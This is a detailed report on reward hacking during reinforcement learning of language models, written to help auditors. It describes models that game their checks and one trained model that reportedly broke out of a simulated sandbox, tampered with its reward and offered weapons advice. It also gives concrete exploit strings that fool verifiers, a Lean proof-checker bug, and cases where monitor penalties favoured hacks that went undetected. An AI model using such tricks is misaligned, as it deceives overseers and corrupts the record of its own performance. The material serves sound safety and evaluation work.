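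Developers can also use a model-based judge to check programs that have passed their tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes such a judge, and the programs it classed as hacks received zero reward.

Continuing the run after the repair works less well once the exploit has spread. Suppose the model solves a problem in 20 percent of its honest attempts. If 10 percent of its rollouts use the exploit, 18 percent of all rollouts earn a reward after the repair, and 96 percent of groups of 16 contain at least one success. If 95 percent use the exploit, only 1 percent earn a reward, and about 85 percent of groups contain no success, so GRPO learns nothing from them.

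Removing problems makes sense when the problems themselves are faulty, for example because their reference answers are wrong. It takes effect immediately, and the developers can put the problems back after fixing them, as Anthropic did with faulty environments during a freeze in April 2026. But if the verifier accepts "{" on any problem, the exploit will still work on the rest after developers remove the problems where someone noticed it.

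Developers should also remove exploits from any rollouts they have saved for training another model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several remedies for a model that had learned to cheat from examples before reinforcement learning began. Removing those examples before the model trained on them kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Penalizing cheating during reinforcement learning also let the model's true performance recover, but the penalties had to undo a habit the model had already learned.

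Returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit loses more training progress than any other response, because it also discards what the model learned legitimately. It makes most sense when the exploit dominates the outputs or has changed the model's behaviour on tasks where the exploit gains no reward.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after two signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats. Neither was a mathematics exploit, and Anthropic does not say whether people or automated monitors noticed them first.

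The notes to the reviewer are a good argument for going back. The model learned the habit in environments whose prompts included a reviewer and carried it into others, so fixing the original environments might not have removed it. Anthropic also changed the environments before resuming training, because the model could otherwise have relearned the habit.

Before choosing a checkpoint, the auditor should run it on some of the affected problems and search the outputs for the pattern. A checkpoint saved before the exploit first earned a reward may already produce failed attempts at it.

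### What can happen if exploits stay in

The most direct harm is lost performance. In the rubric study, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a weak verifier. Its score on an outside medical test peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With a stronger verifier, the score was still rising when training ended.

An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests the harm can go much further. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited in earlier runs or that reviewers had found exploitable. It then tested the model in simulations in which another model made up the result of every action. The trained model was inclined to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated company systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building biological weapons if that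 would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did nothing as severe in the cybersecurity simulations.

However, all 80 environments were exploitable, which is far more exposure than a model gets from one verifier flaw among thousands of sound mathematics problems. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a milder outcome. Its model learned a range of tricks and a slight preference for using them, but it showed almost no other misconduct, and the habit carried over only weakly to tasks other than programming. The wider danger seems to depend on how much of the training rewards cheating, and perhaps on the kind of cheating. Nobody has measured where a mathematics run falls on that scale, and I would not assume it is safe when the flaw is easy to repair.

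### Why penalties can favour the exploits nobody noticed

Giving zero reward to each exploit that a reader or monitor catches, without fixing the verifier, can reinforce the exploits that they miss. Suppose a batch contains 90 exploits of an obvious kind, all of which the monitor catches, and 10 of a subtle kind, all of which it misses. After the penalty, only the subtle exploits still receive reward, so training suppresses the obvious kind and reinforces the subtle kind. The monitor then detects fewer exploits while the subtle kind spreads.

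*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports such a shift in a small model that could cheat on programming problems by overwriting the tests. Without a monitor, 5 percent of its cheating solutions had a block of explanation after the code. When a model-based judge penalised the cheating it detected, the share rose to 29 percent, and these explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss the cheating. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes worked as well as or better than real monitors of similar accuracy, whose mistakes weren't random. Human readers' mistakes aren't random either, so their flags should lead to a fix for the underlying fault where possible.

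### Auditing the repair

Repairing a verifier produces a new one, with faults that nobody has looked for yet. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to fix a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them. The researchers added about 15,000 training pairs, aimed at the exploits they had found, to the original set of about 30,000. The next model trained against the new reward model also exploited it, mostly in different ways.

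Repeatedly searching for exploits and repairing the verifier reduces successful attacks but may not eliminate them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which a model operates a computer through text commands. One AI model attacked each verifier and another repaired it, in turns. Claude Opus 5, with access to the verifier's code, initially succeeded in 96 percent of its attacks. A single repair based on up to 15 known attacks lowered this to 73 percent, and repeated rounds lowered it to 63 percent.

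The single repair also reduced the share of honest attempts that passed from 94 to 83 percent, because it included no checks that the new verifier still accepted legitimate solutions. When the researchers added such checks, the honest pass rate returned to 94 percent, but 83 percent of attacks succeeded. The repeated rounds, which included the same checks, kept the honest pass rate at 91 percent.

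For a mathematics verifier, the auditor can keep one file of correct answers in many notations and another of confirmed exploits. The repaired verifier should accept everything in the first and reject everything in the second. The auditor can then test it on generated answers of the kind used in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* to look for faults that neither file covers.

After training resumes, people need to read a new random sample of rollouts. Any they found clean before the repair came from a model that was learning from a different reward, so those can't count towards the new total.

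In a long run, an auditor should sample soon after the repair and again late in the run, even if the first sample is clean. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired rewards in simulated control tasks by training new models for longer than the repair process had. The extra training improved results in a pandemic simulation, but performance in a glucose monitoring simulation got worse after substantially more training than the repair had covered.

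## Exploits found in runs with answer checkers

Two papers from 2025 give the fullest accounts of training runs in which a model learned to fool its answer checker. In both, people first noticed the problem in a curve, then read outputs to find the cause. These checkers are old by now, but a later experiment shows a newer one failing in much the same way.

### A verifier that accepted a single bracket

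Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, against a two-stage verifier. Math-Verify's rules checked each answer first. If they rejected it, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked it and could accept it. The second stage was meant to accept correct answers that the rules had rejected because of unusual notation, such as 45° when the reference is π/4.

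For one run, the researchers fine-tuned the small model for this job. GPT-4o labelled whether answers to 1,000 problems matched the reference. The small model then wrote its own verdicts on those answers, and the researchers trained it on about 20,000 verdicts that matched GPT-4o's labels.

The training reward surged at around iteration 450, which was the first sign of a problem. To check whether the model had really improved, the researchers had it answer 1,000 random training problems at each saved checkpoint, graded the answers with GPT-4o as an oracle, and compared the average GPT-4o reward with the training reward. The two stayed close until about iteration 450, then diverged. Accuracy on outside tests fell, and training eventually collapsed. Runs that used the rules alone, or the small model without fine-tuning, showed no such gap.

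The researchers then examined the outputs that fooled the verifier. Most were either a single character, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. The paper shows an example of each but does not give the number of outputs they examined.

In one example, the problem was 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the model's answer was "{". In its written reasoning, the verifier treated "{" as the set {0.3}, apparently filling in the rest from the reference, and concluded that this set was equivalent to 0.3. In the other example, the verifier classified a line of gibberish as mathematically equivalent to 2039191.

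By then, comparison with the oracle had already shown that the extra reward was false and roughly when it began. But a different fault, such as the verifier starting to accept badly rounded decimals, would have produced the same gap between the curves, so the auditors had to read the outputs to learn which fault to repair.

The exploit did not undo what the model had learned earlier. The best checkpoint from this run averaged 58.1 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the run with the original small model and 55.1 percent for the run with rules alone. Returning to a checkpoint from before the surge would have kept most of the benefit.

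### Better test scores, weaker verifier

Fine-tuning had improved the verifier's scores on a fixed test made up only of answers the rules had rejected. Average precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, rose from 68 to 73 percent. Recall, the share of right answers accepted, rose from 49 to 62 percent. On problems from the dataset used in the training run, recall rose from 50 to 58 percent, while precision fell from 70 to 69 percent.

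The test missed the weakness because its answers were real attempts by a capable model, which doesn't normally answer a sum with a bracket. The researchers' later test with 13 kinds of worthless answer exposed it. The table gives the percentage of these answers that some of the verifiers accepted:

| Verifier | Lone symbol | Gibberish | Claim to know the answer is correct | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
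| Small model before fine-tuning | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 12.3 |
| Small model after fine-tuning | 29.5 | 10.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4 | 5.5 | 20.8 | 23.7 |
| general-verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 7.7 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

These rates only partly explain what happened in training. Fine-tuning halved the verifier's acceptance of gibberish, yet gibberish became an exploit only in the run with the fine-tuned verifier. There is only one training curve per verifier, so this difference may be partly due to chance.

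xVerify, which resisted nearly everything, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues suspect that written reasoning gives an exploit more to disrupt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in the next two cases also gave bare verdicts and accepted empty answers.

### A judge that rewarded opening phrases

Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, a model 48 times the size of Huang's verifier. It read the question, the response and the reference answer, and replied yes or no. The model being trained was again Qwen2.5-7B, and its 30,000 training questions covered more than mathematics.

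The first signs were a drop in response length to under 30 tokens and a surge in KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. The researchers then looked at the responses and found only openers such as "Solution".

After the run, the model answered 94 percent of 5,000 fresh questions with "Thought Process:" and another 3 percent with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 percent of the responses correct, so anyone looking only at the reward would have thought the model was excellent.

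The length curve had already shown a drastic change in the model's behaviour. But responses can also become short because a model has learned to give answers without showing its work. Reading a handful of the responses was enough to rule out that explanation.

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such responses, which they call "master keys", on a dozen judges. Some judges that other researchers treated as the standard of accuracy accepted them. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7 percent of MATH problems, and OpenAI's o1 accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 37.3 percent of GSM8K problems.

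How often an exploit works can depend heavily on its exact text. General-verifier accepted a blank space on two thirds of MATH problems, a colon on 8.3 percent, and a full stop on 1.3 percent. An auditor who tried only a full stop would have thought the verifier fairly safe.

Larger judges were not always harder to fool. Averaged over all the tests, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6 percent of the empty responses, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted two thirds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge may solve the question itself and then compare its own answer, instead of the model's, with the reference.

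An experiment supports this explanation. Removing the question from the large judge's instructions cut its acceptance of empty responses from 87.6 percent to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on a set of general reasoning questions. Leaving the question out looks like an easy safeguard for mathematics problems with short answers. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was less dependable. It lowered the large judge's average acceptance to 50.9 percent but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's to 40.4 percent.

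The repair added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to 160,000 graded responses, but the graded responses alone accounted for much of the improvement. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on them cut its average acceptance rate from 12.6 to 1.1 percent. Adding the openers lowered the average to 0.1 percent and the worst case from 11.5 to 2.9 percent. So fine-tuning on graded answers doesn't always weaken a verifier, although it did for Huang and colleagues. However, Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judge only on fixed responses, not in a new training run.

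### A newer judge and empty answers

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested a repaired judge in training. They used Qwen3-30B, which is one generation newer than Zhao's judge. It still wrongly accepted at least one of Zhao's ten trick responses on 83 percent of MATH problems.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-30B judged the outputs of a model with only half a billion parameters as it trained on 500 MATH problems. The researchers did ten runs with different random seeds, each with 500 steps of 16 outputs. A simple program also compared each output with the reference answer to count the judge's false positives.

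The first sign was the number of false positives. Five of the ten MATH runs and three of the ten GSM8K runs passed 200, the researchers' threshold for a collapse. The MATH runs averaged 655, but Gupta and Joshi report a median of 168, so a few very bad runs account for most of the total.

The researchers inspected all 13,190 false positives from the 20 runs and found that 88 percent were empty. The model had learned that it could get the judge's approval by writing nothing. In a smaller group, the model repeated fragments of chat formatting, and more than 200 of these outputs resembled "You are a helpful assistant". Software can do most of this sorting because detecting an empty string requires no judgment.

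Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge on strings they had found to fool it and repeated the 20 runs. None collapsed, and the number of empty false positives fell from 11,594 to 74. This is stronger evidence that the repair worked than a test on fixed responses would be, because the model had a chance to find new ways to fool the judge. Two of the ten MATH runs still ended with very short outputs, although false positives stayed low.

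A larger model exploited the unrepaired judge less during training. Three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold. The larger model could solve more of the problems, so empty answers would have raised its reward less.

When general-verifier set the rewards, all five runs collapsed in another way. The model wrote solutions that broke off before giving an answer, and the verifier made up an answer and marked it correct. The bracket that became {0.3} was a similar case, since the verifier there also supplied an answer missing from the response. Auditors should therefore include an empty response and an unfinished solution whenever they test a model-based verifier.

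These runs show that a newer and more capable judge than Zhao's was not safe by default. None of the runs used a judge close to the best models of late 2026, so they don't measure how often such a judge would fail.

### Loose tolerance, faulty extraction and several answers at once

A rule-based checker can have simpler faults, such as accepting answers that are only close, extracting the wrong number, or giving credit when one of several candidate answers is right. First-hand accounts of models exploiting these faults in mathematics training are rare.

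The clearest evidence on loose tolerance comes from the arithmetic runs in which Egashira and colleagues planted the fault. At 256 rollouts per step, the model needed about 12,800 rollouts before nearly all its answers passed. The researchers knew the correct sum for every problem, so their metrics recorded the exploit from the start. In an ordinary run, a reader might not notice a slightly wrong decimal because the working around it can look normal, but comparing the accepted number with the reference would reveal the error.

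The evidence on faulty extraction comes from tests of checkers without any language-model training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes a checker that accepted an output if the first number in it was right, which let through 100 of 120 wrong outputs. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory final answers caught none of those 28, and a tighter numerical comparison then reduced the number to zero.

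A simple search program that chose among prepared answer templates soon found the faulty checker's loopholes. Its average reward from that checker reached 0.97, although a strict checker accepted only 15 percent of its answers. The same paper reports that Math-Verify accepted all ten outputs that mentioned the right value but never marked it as the final answer. Some people would call those answers correct, so this is as much a disagreement about grading rules as a fault in Math-Verify.

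Such a rule could lead a model to mention many values in case one matches. No published report on a mathematics run appears to document a model learning to do this. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since few projects report reading their rewarded rollouts.

### Whether earlier reading would have found the exploits

Reviewers would have recognised almost every instance they read of either 2025 exploit, since a lone bracket or the word "Solution" is obviously not an answer. Detection therefore depended on whether anyone read a sample after the exploit had become common enough to find and before it showed on a curve.

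Neither paper reports how common its exploit was at each step, but an example shows how narrow this window could be. Suppose that the verifier accepts 60 percent of rollouts legitimately and that the exploit adds 5 percentage points, enough to stand out on the reward curve. Exploits then make up 5 of every 65 rewarded rollouts, or 7.7 percent. At that rate, an auditor would need to read 38 randomly chosen rewarded rollouts for a 95 percent chance of finding an exploit, compared with 299 if the prevalence were 1 percent.

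An exploit takes about three doublings to grow from 1 to 7.7 percent. If it doubled every ten steps, an audit of 300 rewarded rollouts could detect it about 30 steps before it showed in the curve. If it doubled every two steps, the lead would be only about six steps. An audit every 100 steps would fall within that lead 30 percent of the time in the slower case and 6 percent in the faster one.

An audit would be more likely to catch an exploit in time if the exploit spread slowly at first. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, each planted exploit had earned hundreds of rewards before its takeover counted as having begun. But collapse can come early. Gupta and Joshi report that most of the collapsed MATH runs with the Qwen3 judge settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps, so a first audit at the halfway point, step 250, would have come too late.

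Software could have flagged both exploits for readers sooner. Huang's run produced 8,192 rollouts per step, and a program could have listed every accepted answer that contained no digits or letters. In Zhao's run, the average response length would have barely changed at first. If responses normally average 300 tokens and 1 percent of them shrink to three tokens, the average falls by only about three tokens. Counting very short rewarded responses would have revealed the change much earlier.

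Huang and colleagues could also have learned more from their oracle, GPT-4o, by listing the individual answers that the verifier accepted and GPT-4o rejected. With 1,000 answers and an average reward of 0.6, sampling error alone is about 3 percentage points either way, so an exploit in 2 percent of all rollouts could stay hidden in the average. The list would probably have included about 20 examples of it.

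Testing the verifier before training would have taken even less work. The fine-tuned verifier accepted lone symbols on 29.5 percent of problems, so submitting one on nine problems would have had a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault. But someone would have had to think of trying a symbol such as a bracket, and Huang and colleagues built their list of patterns only after they had learned from the run what to look for.

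### The data that would settle the question

To learn whether reading rollouts could have revealed an exploit before the training curves did, researchers would need the text of rollouts saved at regular intervals, the verifier's decision on each, and an independent judgment of whether each answer was correct. The verifier's decisions alone are not enough, because correct answers and false positives both appear in the log as accepted.

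Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 answers at each checkpoint, which generated most of the data for an experiment that has not yet been run. Other researchers could give readers random samples of the rewarded answers from successive checkpoints, without saying which run or step each came from, and record when someone first spotted the exploit. Repeating this with many samples would give a detection probability for each checkpoint. Some samples should come from runs with no exploit, so that readers can't assume there is something to find.

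*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an experiment outside mathematics that could be adapted to test human auditors. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately faulty verifiers while an exact verifier scored every rollout, so the gap between false and true reward was visible at each step. According to the paper, earlier work lacked the true reward for individual rollouts, but Egashira and colleagues had it for their arithmetic problems. Adding human readers to either experiment would show how early they notice an exploit, although planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

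The published cases may also make training curves seem more useful than they are, compared with reading rollouts. If someone reading rollouts finds an exploit in 1 percent of them and a colleague quickly fixes the verifier, there is no dramatic collapse to publish. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report the verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. This would reveal more of these cases, but finding out when an exploit began would also require measurements in between.

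## A formal proof checker exploited: DeepSeek-Prover-V2

In April 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of models that write proofs for the Lean proof checker. Less than a day later, a reader outside the company pointed out that two of the published proofs proved nothing. This is the clearest known case in mathematics of people finding an exploit by reading before any metric revealed it, although they were reading finished proofs, not rollouts from the training run.

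### How Lean marks a missing proof

Someone writing a Lean proof can fill a gap with the word "sorry". Lean then treats the missing step as done, so work on the rest can continue, and should warn that the proof is incomplete. The command "apply?" searches Lean's library for results that might prove the current step and prints suggestions. If no suggestion finishes the step, the command fills it with "sorry".

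Both belong to Lean's front end, which turns what a person types into a full proof for the kernel and prints warnings and errors. A verifier that checks only those messages relies on both the front end and the kernel being correct.

### A surprising score

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a large model with 671 billion parameters and a small one with 7 billion. During reinforcement learning, a proof received a reward of 1 if the Lean proof checker accepted it and 0 otherwise. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the large model solved 49 of 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formalised problems from a North American undergraduate competition. The best earlier system in the paper's comparison had solved 8.

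The small model solved 13 problems that the large one had not, in a mode where it writes the proof without reasoning first. The paper's own results show how odd this was:

| Model and mode, 1,024 attempts | ProofNet (textbook problems) | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small, no reasoning | 24.7% | 23 |
| Small, with reasoning | 29.6% | 11 |
| Large, no reasoning | 31.2% | 16 |
| Large, with reasoning | 37.1% | 49 |

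Size and reasoning both helped on ProofNet. But on PutnamBench, the small model did twice as well without reasoning as with it, and it also beat the large model when neither used reasoning.

Ren, Shao and colleagues looked at the outputs for an explanation and found that the small model often used Cardinal.toNat, a function that converts the size of a set into a whole number, while the large model did not. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they suggested that this technique helped the small model with problems about the sizes of finite sets. They printed two examples in an appendix.

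DeepSeek's researchers noticed a strange result, read the outputs behind it and picked out the unusual form, but they took it as a sign of the model's ability. Both printed proofs used "apply?" where the actual reasoning should have been, so checking that step would have exposed the problem. Confidence in Lean may have made such a check seem unnecessary.

### From one remark to a diagnosis

Jiang (2025) announced the record of 49 problems on 30 April in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread on the Lean community's forum. Most early replies were admiring. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, asked DeepSeek for the proofs so he could validate them.

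The next day Wang Jingting, who had tried the small model and liked it, said that both proofs in the appendix used "apply?" and otherwise seemed to prove nothing substantial. Jason Rute, a researcher at the AI company Mistral, agreed that something looked wrong, because the proof ignored most of the problem's assumptions. Marco Dos Santos then ran the first proof through a checking server built for another prover, Kimina. The server classed it as valid only if a "sorry" was allowed.

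To see whether the problem went further, Auguste Poiroux ran an automated check on the proofs DeepSeek had released for miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems. The check found nothing, and Poiroux suggested that DeepSeek had probably made a mistake in the appendix. Five minutes later, Pietro Monticone pointed to a released proof with an unfinished "apply?" in it. Poiroux at first misread "apply?" as "exact?", a similar command, and thought the proof was fine.

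The recheck had missed the proof because it used the same version of Lean as DeepSeek, 4.9.0, and so had the same fault. A plain text search for "apply?" found that one file among the 439 released proofs. A reader sampling 100 of those proofs at random would have had only a 23 percent chance of seeing it.

The cause took longer to find. Participants suspected the program that passes proofs to Lean, and an unrelated bug in a newer version of Lean made the test results harder to interpret. Early on 2 May, Thomas Zhu reproduced the fault in a clean installation of Lean 4.9.0. In versions up to 4.12.0, a failed "apply?" could suppress the warnings and errors that should have followed. Lean then left the theorem out of its records, so the kernel never accepted it, but the printed messages did not show this. Zhu also ran a supposed proof of "False", which can never be true, through an automated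 build without getting an error.

By 5 May, when Rute (2025) summarised the findings for DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, at least three proofs had been found faulty. One was for miniF2F, and the other two were the small model's PutnamBench proofs. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, also raised the doubts publicly.

### Which checks would have caught it

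Rute summarized the available checks. The table also includes SafeVerify, which another forum member had written and later ran on the released proofs.

| Check | What it does | Would it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Lean's messages, as DeepSeek did | Looks for errors and "sorry" warnings | No |
| Full build | Compiles every proof | No |
| lean4checker | Runs the kernel again on the compiled theorems | Not by itself |
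| Axiom listing | Shows which basic assumptions a theorem depends on | Yes |
| Autograder for student work | Compares the submission with a reference statement | Yes |
| SafeVerify | Compares statements, checks axioms and reruns the kernel | Yes |

It is surprising that lean4checker missed the fault, because Rute calls it the gold standard in general. It checks every theorem in the compiled file, but the faulty theorem wasn't there. The axiom listing would have caught the fault because the theorem was missing. It should have shown that the proof depended on "sorry", but it would have given an error that no such theorem existed.

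A verifier should therefore confirm that the expected theorem is present with the expected statement, not just that there were no errors. The model-based judges that accepted empty answers similarly gave credit for something that was missing.

No single check in the table is enough. Relying on the build alone failed on the older version of Lean. In the newer version, 4.19.0, the unrelated bug that had interfered with the tests made the axiom listing show no assumptions for a theorem that contained a "sorry". The build printed an error for that theorem, but the listing alone would have missed the problem.

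Comparing statements also blocks cheating by redefining notation. One forum participant wrote a file that redefined the square root symbol so that √x meant x, and then "proved" that √2 equals 2. SafeVerify rejected the file because the theorem no longer matched the reference.

### What happened to the scores

The exploit did not produce the record. On 3 June, Tsoukalas reported that all 49 proofs submitted for the leaderboard had passed SafeVerify. But Tsoukalas also read them alongside the informal proofs and found that two of the formal statements contained slips that made the problems much easier than intended. With those statements corrected, the score became 47 of 657, still a record by a wide margin. A paper on a later prover, *Goedel-Prover-V2*, uses the corrected figure.

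DeepSeek revised its paper that summer. According to Jiang's thread, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. DeepSeek also removed the faulty miniF2F proof from its released files and reduced the score in that category from 18 of 18 to 17 of 18.

The exploit was almost invisible in the headline scores, even after the correction. It mattered more for the claim that the small model had discovered a skill, and for understanding what the training had rewarded.

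### Whether training reinforced the exploit

The evidence suggests that it did, at least partly. Huajian Xin, one of the paper's authors, also worked on the previous version, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Xin told the forum that the earlier verifier relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should use the same method. Xin had not seen "apply?" in any of the earlier model's proofs.

The faulty miniF2F proof was for a problem in the validation half of the set, which DeepSeek used in training. The first version of the paper reports 222 solved validation problems. DeepSeek collected 220 of them during a stage in which a general model split problems into parts and a small prover worked on the parts. The finished large model solved the other two, which belong to a different category from the problem with the faulty proof. That proof therefore probably dates from training. At that stage, DeepSeek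 added proofs that Lean had accepted to the data for the next round of fine-tuning, so the model may have learned directly from this one.

Members of the forum disagreed about how much the model had learned. Zhu first thought that the faulty miniF2F proof had triggered the bug in newer versions by coincidence. Rute wondered why the model hadn't used the trick to "prove" everything if it worked. This was partly because "apply?" alone produced a warning on simple examples. The warning disappeared only when the proof also contained certain constructions that confused Lean's type system, such as Cardinal.toNat. Zhu then found it suspicious that the small model used this function "completely out of the blue", and concluded that the model had discovered and exploited the bug.

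Reinforcement learning would have favoured the exploit once the model found it. DeepSeek used GRPO with 32 proofs per theorem, so a single accepted proof in a group would have had an advantage of √31, or about 5.6. However, the paper describes this stage as improving the reasoning mode, while the suspicious PutnamBench results came from the non-reasoning mode. The exploit may have spread mainly through fine-tuning on accepted proofs, which also reinforces whatever the verifier accepts.

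Without the training rollouts and a record of which ones Lean accepted, outsiders can't tell when the combination was first rewarded, how often it was rewarded afterwards, or why the small model used it so much more than the large one.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The two mistakes Tsoukalas found are translation errors, which better software around the kernel cannot prevent. An audit counts them as faulty problems, like wrong reference answers, rather than verifier errors.

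One miniF2F problem assumes that (⁴√11)^(3x−3) = 1/5. The formal version wrote the fourth root as a power of 1/4, but Lean evaluated 1/4 as whole-number division, which gives 0. Since 11⁰ is 1, the left side is always 1 and the assumption is false. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved the formal statement by deriving a contradiction from this assumption. Kimina's prover did not find this proof.

DeepSeek's new test set, ProverBench, had similar faults. Rute (2025) warned of such errors in a forum thread, *ProverBench*, on the day of the release. Alex Meiburg then found that about a third of the 325 problems declared extra axioms, many of them incorrectly. One problem concerned a particular linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3. The formal version applied this condition to every linear function T, including the one that is always 0, which implies that 0 = 3.

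Some of the extra axioms only carried over the result of an earlier part of the same problem, so they were not contradictory. Other mistakes made statements false and therefore impossible to prove. Niels Voss looked at three number theory problems and found an error in each.

A reader can spot many of these cases from the proof. If it derives a contradiction from the assumptions alone, or ignores most of them, that is a reason to compare the formal statement with the original problem. Software can also try to prove "False" from each problem's assumptions before training begins. Rute noted that DeepSeek had done something like this for its first prover.

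Faulty statements also matter more as scores rise. By July 2026, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) had solved 587 of PutnamBench's 672 problems, or about 87 percent. At that level, if even a few percent of the statements are faulty, they can make up a large share of the unsolved problems, or of the score difference between two leading models.

### Safeguards during training

In *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025), GasStationManager, who also wrote SafeVerify, proposed adding statements known to be false, called canaries, to the training problems. If Lean accepts a proof of a canary, the verifier has a fault, and no one has to read the proof to find out. If an exploit appears in 1 percent of rollouts and the run includes ten canaries with 32 rollouts each, the chance that at least one of the 320 rollouts reveals the exploit is 96 percent.

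This assumes that the model uses the exploit as often on false statements as on true ones. Rute doubted that, because a language model may not seriously attempt to prove an obviously false statement. The canaries should therefore look plausible. Accepted proofs of them should also earn no reward, or training would reinforce the exploit that the canaries are meant to detect. GasStationManager also worried that repeatedly discarding models caught this way might select for models that avoid canaries.

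Rute suggested running fast checks inside the training loop, and slower, stricter checks at intervals and on all published results. The strict check then serves as an oracle grader, and a person reads every proof on which the two checks give different results.

Language models can help people check proofs, but they also raise false alarms. GasStationManager gave the faulty miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both leading models in May 2025. Without access to Lean, both models identified the "apply?" line as a gap. They also rejected a correct proof that relied on heavy computation, and o3 reported several errors that weren't there.

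Strict rules can also exclude legitimate proofs. SafeVerify accepts only Lean's three standard axioms, so it rejected 11 of Kimina's miniF2F solutions that used "native_decide", a command that relies on compiled code to do a calculation. In at least one of them, the command only counted the members of a small set.

### Lean bugs found in 2026

Current versions of Lean no longer had the front-end fault when DeepSeek's models exploited it. Since then, people have found faults in the kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026), version 4.32.1 fixed a bug on 22 July that let a malicious program inside a proof file make the kernel accept any theorem, true or false. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It did not affect people who used comparator, a separate tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Rute (2025) described comparator in December as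 in beta at best, but by July 2026 it was Lean's recommended method.

Six days later, version 4.32.2 fixed a second kernel bug, discovered by Ramana Kumar. It could be exploited even when using comparator, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). The independent checker nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a different fault in nanoda. Nanoda's developers had fixed that fault shortly before, so the notes advise users to update both Lean and nanoda. The notes for version 4.33.0 repeat the advice to use an external checker alongside comparator.

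A June presentation from Lean (2026) had argued that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Kumar's example shows the limit of that argument, since two checkers can accept the same invalid proof for different reasons. It is still much harder to find an invalid proof that both accept than one that either accepts.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits described a third bug, this one outside the kernel, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). A mismatch between Lean's logical definitions and its compiled code allows a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The axiom listing shows an extra assumption, so a verifier that allows only the three standard axioms would reject the proof. Lean's developers fixed the bug in a preliminary release of version 4.34.0.

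People found all three bugs by examining Lean, two of them with AI assistance. None of these reports involves a model in training. Both kernel bugs required a program that manipulates Lean from inside the proof file, which an ordinary mathematics proof doesn't need. Developers can reduce a training run's exposure by rejecting such programs and keeping Lean and its external checkers up to date. DeepSeek's evaluation in April 2025 used a version of Lean from the previous summer, and Poiroux noted that version 4.15.0 would have reported the missing proof.

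## How laboratories and open projects organize the review

The Lean users who exposed DeepSeek's faulty proofs were volunteers reading a published appendix. A laboratory that wants to find such faults during training has to make someone responsible for looking. In several reports from 2026, Anthropic described how it does this. The reports cover all of its reinforcement learning, and most of their examples come from programming and computer use, with only a few from mathematics.

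Much of Anthropic's review deals with whole environments rather than single rollouts. An environment consists of a set of tasks, the tools the model may use, and the code that sets the reward. In a mathematics run, a problem set and its verifier would make up one environment.

### From a few classifiers to every environment

Liu and Hu (2026), who compiled what Anthropic's model cards disclose about reward hacking, trace the company's automated monitoring to Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. That model tended to exploit its rewards, and Anthropic did not notice until late in training. The company then built more monitoring tools with each new model, starting with a handful of classifiers. By spring 2026, software was reviewing every environment before and during training runs.

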